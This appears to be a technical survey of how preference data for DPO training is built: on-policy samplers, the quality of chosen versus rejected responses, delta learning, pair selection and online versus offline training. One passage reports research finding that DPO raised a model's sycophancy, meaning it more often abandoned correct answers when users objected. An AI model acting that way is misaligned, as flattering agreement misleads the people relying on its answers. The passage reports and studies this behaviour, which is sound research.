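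$$h_+=(1+\beta)\,h_\theta-\beta\,h_{\mathrm{ref}},\qquad h_-=(1-\beta)\,h_\theta+\beta\,h_{\mathrm{ref}}$$

where $h_\theta$ and $h_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the logits of the policy and the reference. With $\beta=0.1$, a token that training has raised from 30% to 60% gets 63% in one response and 57% in the other. The spread is much narrower than the 74% and 44% of Shi and colleagues' sampler.

The proof relies on the same cancellation of the sigmoid's slope, which turns a difference in winning probabilities into a difference in rewards. Because the pairs also centre on the current policy, the DPO gradient becomes a multiple of the gradient of $J$, plus a second-order error. Unlike the results on quadratic convergence, this result allows responses to share parameters, so it applies to neural networks. However, it describes only the direction of a single step and gives no convergence rate for training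 as a whole. The exact version needs normalising constants that are impractical to compute, so PILAF replaces them with 1.

Feng and colleagues tested PILAF on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, using prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. They used a reward model in place of human labellers. The table shows the results of a second round of iterative DPO, in which every method started from the same first-round model. It also shows the results of a separate comparison in online DPO.

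| Sampler | Iterative: reward | Iterative: KL | Iterative: $J$ | Online: reward | Online: KL | Online: $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the current policy | −10.16 | 35.2 | −13.68 | −4.96 | 21.5 | −7.11 |
| Best and worst of 8 | −10.13 | 32.4 | −13.37 | −5.54 | 12.4 | −6.77 |
| One from the reference policy (XPO) | −10.51 | 22.9 | −12.80 | −6.42 | 16.5 | −8.96 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.0 | −12.30 | −4.88 | 15.4 | −6.42 |

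PILAF had the highest $J$ in both settings. In iterative DPO, it reached the other methods' final rewards about halfway through training, taking about 40% less training time. In online DPO, its reward was almost the same as ordinary sampling's, and its advantage was keeping the policy closer to the reference. The best-of-8 method was weaker than usual here because it had to pick candidates by the policy's implicit reward instead of the reward model's scores.

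Feng and colleagues estimate that generating a PILAF pair takes 1.5 times as much compute as generating an ordinary pair, because half the pairs require running both models. Using 40% fewer pairs therefore reduces generation compute by about 10% and labelling by 40%. This makes PILAF most attractive when people do the labelling, but the experiment used no human labels. Its labeller followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly and also judged the results.

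None of the language-model experiments reproduces a theoretical convergence rate. The benefit of sampling new responses from the current policy has the broadest support, since it appears with several models, datasets and losses, and in the summarisation experiment with a separate judge. The evidence that more sophisticated samplers improve on plain on-policy DPO is weaker. Shi and colleagues' gain is clear on only one of two datasets, XPO's is within the variation between seeds, and PILAF's was measured with the same reward model that supplied its labels.

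## Does the quality of the chosen or the rejected response matter more?

Developers can improve a preference dataset by finding better chosen responses or by finding rejected responses that contrast more usefully with them. Two papers from 2025 seem to disagree on which to do. Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen responses largely determines the result. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* reports that chosen responses can be weaker than those of the model being trained, as long as they are better than the rejected ones. The main experiments in both papers started from the same 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 SFT model, so the starting model can't explain the disagreement.

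### The optimum as a ratio of two distributions

Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of chosen responses to a prompt and $\pi_l$ the distribution of rejected ones. Pan and colleagues assume that each pair combines one independent draw from each. A pair with $y$ chosen and $y'$ rejected then has probability $\pi_w(y)\,\pi_l(y')$, and the reverse pair has probability $\pi_w(y')\,\pi_l(y)$. When the two responses meet, the odds that $y$ is the chosen one are therefore

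$$\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)}\;\Big/\;\frac{\pi_w(y')}{\pi_l(y')}$$

*Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) shows that, at the DPO optimum, the ratio between two responses' probabilities equals its reference value times these odds raised to the power $1/\beta$. Putting the two together gives the result that Pan and colleagues derive by differentiating the loss:

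$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Independence implies the Bradley–Terry assumption, although Pan and colleagues present this formula as free of it. The log of the odds above is a difference between two numbers, one for each response, which is the Bradley–Terry form with $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$ as the reward. The formula drops only the requirement that the reward measure what people want, so the reward can reflect length or formatting as easily as quality.

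Ordinary labelled data violate the independence assumption. Suppose a sampler draws responses A and B equally often, A's reward is 3 units higher, and the labeller follows Bradley–Terry. DPO's true optimum recovers the difference of 3. Putting the overall frequencies of chosen and rejected responses into the formula gives only 1.95, because pairs of two As or two Bs add the same response to both sets. The formula fits better when one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, as in delta learning.

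### A worked example

Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and a prompt has a good, a middling and a bad response.

| | Good | Middling | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Chosen responses | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Rejected responses | 30% | 35% | 35% |
| Chosen ÷ rejected | 1.33 | 1 | 0.71 |
| The same to the power 10 | 17.8 | 1 | 0.035 |
| Policy at the optimum | 96.7% | 3.3% | 0.1% |

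The chosen responses are worse overall than the reference policy's own. Supervised fine-tuning on them would lower the probability of the good response from 50% to 40%. DPO raises it to about 97%, because the good response is more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones, and the exponent magnifies that difference.

The rejected responses have just as much influence on the ratio. If they change to 40% good, 30% middling and 30% bad while the chosen ones stay the same, the good response falls to 26% and the middling one rises to 72%. In the case that *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) analyses, the chosen responses are simply the reference policy's ordinary outputs. DPO then reaches a target policy $\pi^*$ if the rejected responses follow

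$$\pi_l(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi^*(y)}\right)^{\beta}$$

In the example, rejected responses that are 39.3% good, 31.4% middling and 29.3% bad would lead to the same 97% policy, and all of the improvement would come from the choice of what to reject.

The chosen responses may matter more because, as Pan and colleagues point out, the ratio is usually close to zero where $\pi_w$ is close to zero, whatever the exact value of $\pi_l$. Adding more nonsense to the rejected responses therefore changes little if the chosen ones contain none. This is a good reason to expect small returns from making rejected responses ever worse, but it doesn't apply to rejected responses that resemble the chosen ones.

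They also argue that a model can't be expected to write much better responses than the chosen ones. When the rejected responses come from the reference policy, the optimum with $\beta=1$ is indeed $\pi_w$ itself, but with $\beta=0.1$ it is much further from the reference policy than $\pi_w$ is. If the chosen responses in the example were 60% good, 25% middling and 15% bad, the optimum with $\beta=0.1$ would give the good response a probability of 98%.

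### When DPO turns into supervised fine-tuning

The chosen responses do set a ceiling in Pan and colleagues' online setting, where they stay fixed and the current policy writes every rejected response. When $\beta$ is small, every pair keeps a weight near its initial 1/2, so the average step is approximately

$$-\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}\approx\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y_w}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y_l\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]\Big)$$

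The second average is zero. The policy produces each response with probability $\pi_\theta$, and $\sum_y\pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta=\nabla\sum_y\pi_\theta=\nabla 1=0$. Only the gradient of supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses remains, multiplied by $\beta/2$. Keeping the next term of the sigmoid, $\sigma(z)\approx\tfrac12+\tfrac z4$, adds a penalty for leaving the reference policy, so that DPO approximately minimises

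$$\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(-\mathbb{E}_{y_w}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big]+\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)$$

The expansion also slightly changes the weights on the chosen responses, and it becomes inaccurate once training has separated the chosen response from the rejected one in each pair. At a gap of 2 in implicit reward, the true weight is 0.12 and the approximate weight is zero.

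If the rejected responses are sampled from the current policy, they improve as the policy learns to write like the chosen source, and the contrast that could move the policy past that source disappears. With fixed rejected responses the contrast remains, which is why the optimum in the worked example lies beyond the chosen data.

Pan and colleagues compared this form of online DPO with further supervised fine-tuning on the same chosen responses. On UltraFeedback, online DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for fine-tuning. On Open Assistant 2, a smaller dataset, the win rates were 19.0% and 18.7%. Scores on four other benchmarks differed by less than a point. The theory predicts such similar scores, though they don't prove that the two methods learn the same thing.

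### Five tiers of quality

Pan and colleagues' main experiments used ordinary offline DPO with $\beta=0.1$. For each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts and 4,603 Open Assistant 2 prompts, they collected five responses, some from the datasets and some from Mistral models, and ranked them with a reward model. One set of runs kept the worst response as the rejected one and varied the quality tier of the chosen one. The other kept the best response as the chosen one and varied the tier of the rejected one. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three runs. The starting model scored 12.7%.

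| Tier of the varied response | UltraFeedback, chosen varies | UltraFeedback, rejected varies | Open Assistant 2, chosen varies | Open Assistant 2, rejected varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | – | 36.5 | – | 20.9 |
| Low | 25.8 | 34.5 | 15.2 | 19.2 |
| Medium | 26.7 | 34.2 | 17.0 | 19.3 |
| High | 30.9 | 33.6 | 17.4 | 19.6 |
| Best | 36.5 | – | 20.9 | – |

On UltraFeedback, better chosen responses raised the win rate by 10.7 points, and worse rejected responses raised it by 2.9. The tiers are unevenly spaced in reward, and correcting for this increases the relative difference. The average reward of the chosen responses rose by about 4 units from the low tier to the best, while that of the rejected responses fell by about 5.3 from the high tier to the worst. Each unit of change in reward therefore raised the win rate by about 2.7 points on the chosen side and 0.5 on the rejected side.

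Raising the chosen tier also widens the gap between the two responses. To separate quality from gap, Pan and colleagues built six more datasets from UltraFeedback:

| Comparison | Average chosen reward | Average gap | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better responses, large gap | −5.15 → −2.98 | 3.45 → 3.54 | 24.3 → 33.0 (+8.7) |
| Better responses, small gap | −6.59 → −3.56 | 1.49 → 1.34 | 21.3 → 28.4 (+7.1) |
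| Wider gap, same chosen responses | −2.98 | 1.92 → 3.54 | 31.6 → 33.0 (+1.4) |
| Wider gap, same chosen responses | −3.56 | 1.34 → 4.51 | 28.4 → 29.2 (+0.8) |

The second and fourth rows are the fairest to compare because the changes are nearly equal in size. Raising the chosen responses by 3 units added 7.1 points, while widening the gap by 3.2 units added 0.8 points. But with the gap fixed, the rejected responses had to improve along with the chosen ones, so the first two rows measure the effect of improving both responses, not just the chosen ones.

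*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) argues that rejected responses have the dominant influence on the loss, and proposes a variant, Bounded-DPO, that limits it. This claim is compatible with these results, because rejected responses can have the most influence during training even if making them worse does little to improve the final model.

Where a rejected response comes from may matter more than its quality. Pan and colleagues replaced part of the data with responses from the SFT model, using the highest-scoring of eight for each affected prompt. With the best chosen responses, replacing 10% of the data raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%, and replacing 20% raised it to 39.2%. Varying the quality of the rejected responses across all tiers had changed the win rate by less. Scores on the GSM8K maths problems rose by more than a point, but scores on TruthfulQA, a test of resisting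 common misconceptions, fell by about two.

With weaker chosen responses, the same shares of on-policy data raised the win rate from 25.8% to only 27.7% and 27.4%. Pan and colleagues conclude that on-policy data amplify the benefit of good chosen responses but can't make up for poor ones. This small gain may be overstated, because the average reward they list for the weaker chosen responses is that of the medium tier, whose win rate without on-policy data was 26.7%. The paper also describes the new responses as rejected ones, but its algorithm makes the model's response the chosen one whenever it outscores the original, so it is unclear which side of the pair changed.

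### Weak responses that improve a stronger model

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* trains two Llama models on data that should be useless on Pan and colleagues' account. It uses UltraFeedback with every response removed that came from a model at least about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it from 63.9 to 64.5. The 3-billion-parameter model's average fell from 57.8 to 54.0 with fine-tuning and rose from 57.8 to 59.0 with DPO.

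A controlled experiment shows the extrapolation most clearly. Llama 3.2 3B normally writes 5.9 sections with bold headings per response. The researchers trained it on responses with two or three such sections.

| Training | Sections written afterwards |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 3 sections | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

No training example had more sections than the model already wrote. DPO still pushed the model in the direction of the difference between the chosen and rejected responses, until the model was turning almost every word into a heading.

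Quality showed the same pattern, but the effect was much smaller. Training Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own responses to those of the 3-billion-parameter model raised its average from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the labels lowered it to 63.2, and fine-tuning on its own responses lowered it to 62.7. This setup is close to one where the chosen responses come from the reference policy, and it shows that the rejected responses can supply the whole training signal. A gain of 0.4 points is weak evidence on its own, but the drop with reversed labels makes it more convincing.

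The largest experiment replaced the preference data for Tulu 3. In the original recipe, strong models, some with more than 70 billion parameters, respond to 271,000 prompts, and GPT-4o scores the responses at a cost of about $10,000. In the replacement, one small model writes every chosen response and the next smaller model in its family writes every rejected one, with no scoring. The table gives averages over 11 benchmarks.

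| Preference data | Average of the chosen model | Average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (Tulu 3 SFT) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tulu 3 pairs | – | 63.0 |

The best small pair performed as well as the original data. GPT-4o's labels matched 80.5% of the pair's labels, and training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave almost the same average, 62.9.

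An average can hide a model's strengths, though. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 63.1 on the MATH benchmark, about twice the SFT model's 31.2, so its chosen responses to maths questions were not weak. The Llama pair is a cleaner case because its chosen model scored slightly below the SFT model on GSM8K, at 75.7 against 76.0, yet training on its pairs raised the score to 81.5.

### Why a difference between weak teachers can help

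The paper also proves a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, where a model is a direction $\theta$ in space and its accuracy depends on the angle between $\theta$ and the true direction $\theta^*$. One teacher supplies the preferred labels and a less accurate teacher supplies the rejected ones. With a simplified preference loss, the average training step moves the student along

$$\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert}-\frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

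where $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ are the preferred and rejected teachers. Because $\theta_c$ lies closer to $\theta^*$, this difference always has a component towards $\theta^*$, however poor both teachers are. It also contains the teachers' errors. Those do harm when they line up with the student's own errors, which is unlikely for random directions in a space with many dimensions. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of possible teacher pairs improve the student once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

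The theorem requires training to stop at the right time, because the teachers' errors build up if the student continues in the same direction. Real teachers aren't random directions either, since two models from the same family may share a habit that the student also has.

### Olmo 3 and reasoning models

Delta learning soon became part of a production training recipe. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a reasoning model that no longer benefited from supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's completions. Pairing those completions with much worse ones gave a useful signal for DPO. For the ordinary chat model, the developers used a mixed dataset. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026), it contains 125,000 delta pairs with Qwen3-32B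 preferred to Qwen3-0.6B, another 125,000 pairs that GPT-4.1 selected from the responses of 23 models, and 10,000 multi-turn pairs.

*Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in an 8B-parameter reasoning model. Preference pairs from a 7B and a 3B model improved it about as much as pairs of program-checked answers from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, but fine-tuning it on the 7B model's solutions made it worse. When stronger models wrote the chosen responses and the same model still wrote the rejected ones, maths scores barely changed, while science and coding scores rose. This change both improved the chosen responses and widened the gap between chosen and rejected, so it can't show which of the two mattered.

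Another experiment by Lee and colleagues complicates the explanation. They paired one model's solutions to 3,500 maths problems in all four combinations of right and wrong answers. The student's maths score rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0% in every case, even when the training data preferred wrong answers to right ones. They infer that the signal lies more in the quality of the reasoning than in the final answer. But part of the gain may come from DPO on this kind of text, regardless of the labels. That can't be true everywhere, because reversing the labels in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* lowered performance.

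### How both findings can hold

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* measured the effect of chosen quality using all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Gains were smaller when the chosen responses came from a model much weaker than the student. Once that model was as good as the student, using a stronger one hardly helped. Widening the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses increased the gains only until the gap reached about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale.

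Much of the conflict with Pan and colleagues comes from the choice of benchmark. They emphasise AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares whole answers, while the 21 pairings were scored on an average of 11 benchmarks, most of which test for correct answers. In Pan and colleagues' own UltraFeedback results, improving the chosen responses from low to best quality added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 but an average of only about 3 points on the other four benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 scores also varied the most across the small-model datasets, from 15.8% to 36.1%, while the overall averages stayed between 59.3 and 63.4.

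The datasets differ too. Fine-tuning on Pan and colleagues' best responses alone nearly tripled the student's win rate, so those responses were far better than what the student wrote. A student in that position can improve a lot by imitation, and better examples help it directly. When the chosen responses are no better than the student's own, the student can learn only from the contrast between chosen and rejected responses. Developers with access to a much stronger model should therefore focus on the chosen responses, while those whose model already matches its teachers need informative rejected ones.

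### When extrapolation fails

DPO amplifies every difference between chosen and rejected responses, including those unrelated to quality. Suppose 90% of chosen responses and 60% of rejected ones use bullet points. Bullet points alone would predict the label correctly only 65% of the time. But at $\beta=0.1$, if nothing else differs, the DPO optimum multiplies the model's odds of using them by $6^{10}$, or about 60 million.

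Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found that this is a serious problem when only two models write all the responses. If a feature appears in a share $p_c$ of the chosen model's responses and $p_r$ of the rejected model's, it predicts the label with accuracy

$$\frac12+\frac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

and collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't reduce this. In their data, Qwen3-4B wrote the longer response in 82% of its pairs with Qwen3-0.6B, compared with 55% for the chosen response in a dataset with many generators and a judge. Two Olmo 2 models wrote responses of similar length, but on maths problems a simple classifier could still separate chosen from rejected fairly well by formatting alone. For another pair of models, it separated them perfectly.

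Curci and colleagues' training results were much worse than those in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. The judged, multi-model dataset raised a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model's average over four benchmarks by 4.8 points, whereas datasets from single pairs of models lowered it by 0.1 on average. Six other models also gained less from the single pair the researchers first tested. During training, the students learned to rank the single-pair data far more accurately without improving on the benchmarks, as one would expect if they were learning shortcuts. Using nine generators without a judge helped three of four students, raising one model's average gain from 0.8 to 2.0 points. The experiments don't prove that the shortcuts caused the poor results, because the researchers never removed only the shortcuts. It is also unclear why single pairs worked so well for Tulu 3, though the students, prompts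 and generators all differed.

An unwanted difference between chosen and rejected responses can be invisible in individual pairs. Blank and colleagues measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, DPO raised this rate from 12% to 32%. Training on the delta pairs alone gave 35%, and reversing their labels gave 0.6%. Yet the pairs contain no clear examples of the behaviour, and chosen responses agree with users no more often than rejected ones. Across 15 pairs of teachers, the log ratio of the two teachers' own rates explained 76% of the variation in the student's rate. This supports the density-ratio formula's account of whether a trait becomes more or less common, but it doesn't test the exponent. The formula alone also can't explain how the trait spreads to prompts unlike those in the data.

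A dataset can also fail because both responses in each pair are too good. Of the 21 pairings in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, the only ones that left the student worse than before took the chosen response from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected response from its 32- or 14-billion-parameter relative. Both responses became less likely during training, and the researchers suspect that DPO was suppressing good behaviour that the student had yet to learn. The formula doesn't prevent this, because if neither teacher would write the student's usual responses, those responses are outside the sampler's support and the data don't determine what happens to them.

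The exponent magnifies sampling errors in the ratio too, though training normally stops well before the optimum, which limits the damage.

A larger model isn't always a better teacher. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) used known answers to check labels that prefer the larger model's response. In most pairs, both responses were wrong, so the check couldn't rank them. Among the rest, the labels were right for 85% to 89% of pairs on agentic tasks but only about 66% on reasoning tasks. In one family of search models, training a Qwen3-8B student to prefer the 7-billion-parameter model's responses over the 3-billion-parameter model's lowered its score on MuSiQue, a question-answering benchmark, by 1.3 points. The paper suggests this happened because the two search models had trained on tasks of different difficulty and so had improved in different ways.

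### Selecting pairs by margin and difficulty

Developers can keep only the most useful pairs from the data they have instead of generating better responses. In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) select pairs with large reward margins. They combine the margin from external reward models with the one implied by the policy. In iterative DPO, training on 25% of the newly generated data improved results by roughly 3%. Labels are more reliable when the margin is large because, under the Bradley–Terry model, the worse response is then seldom preferred. Large-margin pairs also tend to have better chosen responses, which is how Pan and colleagues explain the benefit of contrast.

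*Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) argues for smaller gaps, because DPO gives little weight to a pair that the policy already separates easily. The two arguments concern different margins. A reward model's margin shows how clearly one response is better, while the policy's own margin shows how much of that difference it has already learned. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, report that the two margins often identify different pairs as good. They select pairs by the distance between the policy's current margin and the reward model's target, which favours clear differences that the policy has not yet learned. They report better results with this method than with either margin alone.

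A pair can have a clear label and still be too hard for the model to learn from. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) identifies difficult pairs by their high validation loss, meaning that a model trained on other pairs ranks them wrongly or with little confidence. In experiments with four SFT models on UltraFeedback, including these pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4%. A wrong label can also cause high loss, so filtering out high-loss pairs may remove labeling errors as well as hard pairs.

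A preference pair's value, like its difficulty, depends on the model being trained. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) estimated how individual pairs affect validation performance and found that a pair that helps one model can harm another. Selecting data once with an outside reward model therefore can't produce the best subset for every model. For reasoning, Lee and colleagues had a language model rate how logically each step followed from the last, and kept the pairs with the largest difference in ratings. Training on 5,000 such pairs matched or beat training on all 16,500.

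## Why do a model's own responses often train it better?

Models usually improve more when DPO trains them on their own current responses than on a fixed dataset. There are three plausible explanations, and they make different predictions.

One possible explanation is freshness. New responses contain the mistakes the model currently makes, so a preference pair would become less useful as the model changes. If so, the same pairs should work less well in a different order. A second possible explanation is coverage. A model that writes new responses throughout training may collect a more useful set than a fixed dataset contains. If so, the collected pairs should work in any order. The third is quality. The model improves during training, so its later responses would be better examples. If so, a dataset written by the finished model should train the starting model well.

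### Feedback from a larger model

*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was an early paper that compared online and offline DPO using human raters. In online DPO, PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, trained on its own responses, which the much larger PaLM 2-L labelled. Offline DPO used existing datasets of human preferences, whose responses came from other models.

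Raters preferred the online model's summaries of Reddit posts in 64% of comparisons and the offline model's in 8%, and called the rest ties. The corresponding figures were 59% and 20% for helpfulness, and 60% and 4% for harmlessness. The offline model's win rate against the SFT model fell sharply after about 3,500 steps, while the online model's kept rising. The online model wrote longer answers, which raters tend to favour, but it still scored higher when the answers were of similar length.

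This comparison changed the labels as well as the responses. With smaller annotators, the advantage on summaries disappeared:

| Annotator | Online model's win rate against offline DPO |
|---|---|
| PaLM 2-L | 82% |
| PaLM 2-S | 47% |
| PaLM 2-XS | 36% |

Gemini Pro judged these comparisons. Human raters saw less difference with the smallest annotator, giving the online model 3.41 out of 5 and the offline model 3.46. On the helpfulness task, a PaLM 2-S model trained online with PaLM 2-XS's labels beat offline DPO 59% of the time. A model's own responses can therefore help even with a weak annotator, but the large win on summaries depended on labels from PaLM 2-L.

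Guo and colleagues also tried online DPO with a fixed reward model as the labeller. The resulting model won fewer than 30% of comparisons against one trained by online DPO with PaLM 2-L as the labeller. They suspect that the reward model scored new responses poorly because it was trained on older responses that didn't cover them.

### Where the best responses lie

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) separated the effect of on-policy sampling from that of the *negative gradient*, which lowers the probability of worse responses. Earlier comparisons had mixed the two. Offline DPO has only the negative gradient, PPO has both, and supervised fine-tuning on chosen responses has neither.

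They built tasks in which the reward depends only on a response's length, so the ideal behaviour is known. In the first and third tasks below, the reference policy rarely writes the ideal responses.

| Task | Best length | Preference data | Does fresher data help? | Does offline DPO beat fine-tuning on chosen responses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min Length | As short as possible | Similar to the reference policy's responses | Yes | Yes |
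| Mode Length | The dataset's average | Similar to the reference policy's responses | Hardly | No, about equal |
| Skew Length | As short as possible | Mostly much shorter | Yes, by a wider margin | Yes |

Tajwar and colleagues varied freshness by changing how many responses the policy generated before each refresh, while keeping the number used in each update fixed. They ran this test with PPO and two other algorithms that learn from a reward model's scores. The same pattern appeared when they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on AlpacaFarm's more realistic instructions, although that test didn't include DPO.

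Their theoretical explanation starts from the identity that the RLHF objective equals a constant minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. On-policy reinforcement learning therefore minimises this *reverse* KL divergence. Supervised fine-tuning on good responses minimises the *forward* divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)$, for a suitable target. If each response has its own score, one gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the log-probability of $y$ by

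$$\text{forward: }\;\eta\big(\pi^*(y)-\pi(y)\big),\qquad \text{reverse: }\;\eta\,\pi(y)\Big(\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi(y)}+\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)\Big)$$

plus a constant that is the same for every response. Suppose the policy gives two responses 40% each, and the ideal policy gives them 60% and 10%. One step widens the gap between their log-probabilities by $0.50\eta$ with the forward divergence and $0.72\eta$ with the reverse. If the policy instead starts with 1% for each, the forward step is still $0.50\eta$ but the reverse step is only $0.018\eta$. The theorem that favours the reverse divergence accordingly requires a minimum starting probability.

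This can be reconciled with the finding that on-policy sampling helps most when the best responses are rare, if the policy can reach those responses gradually. For example, a model that usually writes 200 words sometimes writes 150, and after training on those shorter responses it sometimes writes 100. But a rare response can still be out of reach if no similar responses lead up to it, as the convergence proofs show.

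On-policy sampling and the negative gradient also worked well together. On Skew Length, on-policy DPO reached an average length of 0, the best possible, compared with 11.8 for offline DPO and 15.8 for PPO. Offline DPO's result had a reported spread of 14.0, so the size of the gap between it and on-policy DPO is uncertain.

### Testing the explanations one at a time

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested the three explanations most directly, in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They used IPO, a relative of DPO that pushes the margin between two responses towards a fixed target instead of always widening it. They replaced human labellers with an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model, which relabelled four public datasets.

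Tang and colleagues trained the offline policy directly on the golden labels. For online training, they fitted a 770-million-parameter preference model to the same labels and used it to judge the policy's new responses. The online policy therefore had no extra preference information, and its labels were less accurate. It still reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets, and generally a higher win rate at the same KL divergence from the SFT model. The advantage was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for the other two datasets. Better labels can't explain this result, although they could explain the one in Guo and colleagues' main comparison.

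To test coverage, the researchers saved every pair from the online run and trained a new policy on them. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run almost exactly. Training on the same pairs and labels in random order did little better than training on the ordinary offline dataset, except on a dataset from Chatbot Arena, where it came close to online training. Coverage alone therefore explains little of the gap between online and offline training on the other three datasets.

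That result also limits what the coverage theory can explain. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* assumes that training finds the best fit to its data, and the best fit to a set of pairs doesn't depend on their order. Real training takes a limited number of gradient steps, and the order of the pairs affects the resulting model.

To test the effect of response quality, Tang and colleagues used the final online policy to generate both responses in every pair and the golden model to label them. Offline training on this dataset barely improved on the SFT model, even after 20,000 steps, so better responses are evidently not enough. This doesn't contradict Pan and colleagues' finding that better *chosen* responses help, because the rejected responses were also much better than the SFT model's own. The result resembles the failures in *The Delta Learning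 Hypothesis*, where both responses came from models far stronger than the student.

Results from mixed pairs also support the freshness explanation. The model trained better on pairs that combined an SFT response with one from the online policy at step 800 than on pairs that combined online policy responses from steps 800 and 4,000. Both datasets contrast a weaker model with a stronger one, but only the first includes responses that the starting model would write. The original dataset also did well, probably because the SFT model had been fine-tuned on that dataset's responses and wrote similar ones.

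### Better at ranking, worse at writing

Tang and colleagues also tested whether offline policies generate poor responses because they rank responses poorly. They used each policy's implicit rewards to predict which response in a pair the golden model preferred. Offline policies predicted 60% to 70% of the dataset's pairs correctly and online policies slightly under 50%, yet the online policies generated better responses. Among the offline runs, accuracy barely correlated with win rate.

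Their measurements suggest why. The dataset's chosen responses became less likely in every run, and the drop was largest in offline training. This drop is called likelihood displacement. When it happens offline, the policy can rank pairs correctly while probability moves to bad responses that no pair contains. If it happens in online training, the policy soon generates some of those bad responses, and training on the judge's labels makes them less likely again. This correction requires fresh responses, which may be why shuffling the saved data did so much harm.

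Results with a different loss support this account. When Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with supervised fine-tuning on the better response of each pair, the shuffled online data worked about as well as fresh data, but ordinary offline data still did worse on two of the three datasets. Coverage therefore explains more of the gap when training doesn't push down rejected responses, and freshness seems to matter more when it does.

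Tang and colleagues also repeated the experiment with policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters. On two of three tasks, the larger models got much closer to online performance when trained on shuffled online data, while the gap between ordinary offline data and online training shrank more slowly. Larger models may be better at using pairs in any order, so coverage could matter more for current models than the original results suggest.

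### Offline, semi-online and online training compared

In 2025, Lanchantin and colleagues trained a stronger model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on responses either from its starting version (offline) or from copies refreshed every $s$ updates. Unlike in Guo and colleagues' comparison, the same judge labelled the responses in every run of a given task, so the effect of a change of labeller can't be mistaken for the effect of the responses' age.

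They also ran group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm common in training reasoning models. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. It then makes responses above the average more likely and those below it less likely. DPO uses only two responses from each group.

The table gives accuracy on two maths test sets and scores on two chat benchmarks. The maths and chat columns come from separately trained models. GPT-4 Turbo judged the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, and GPT-4o judged Arena-Hard.

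| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
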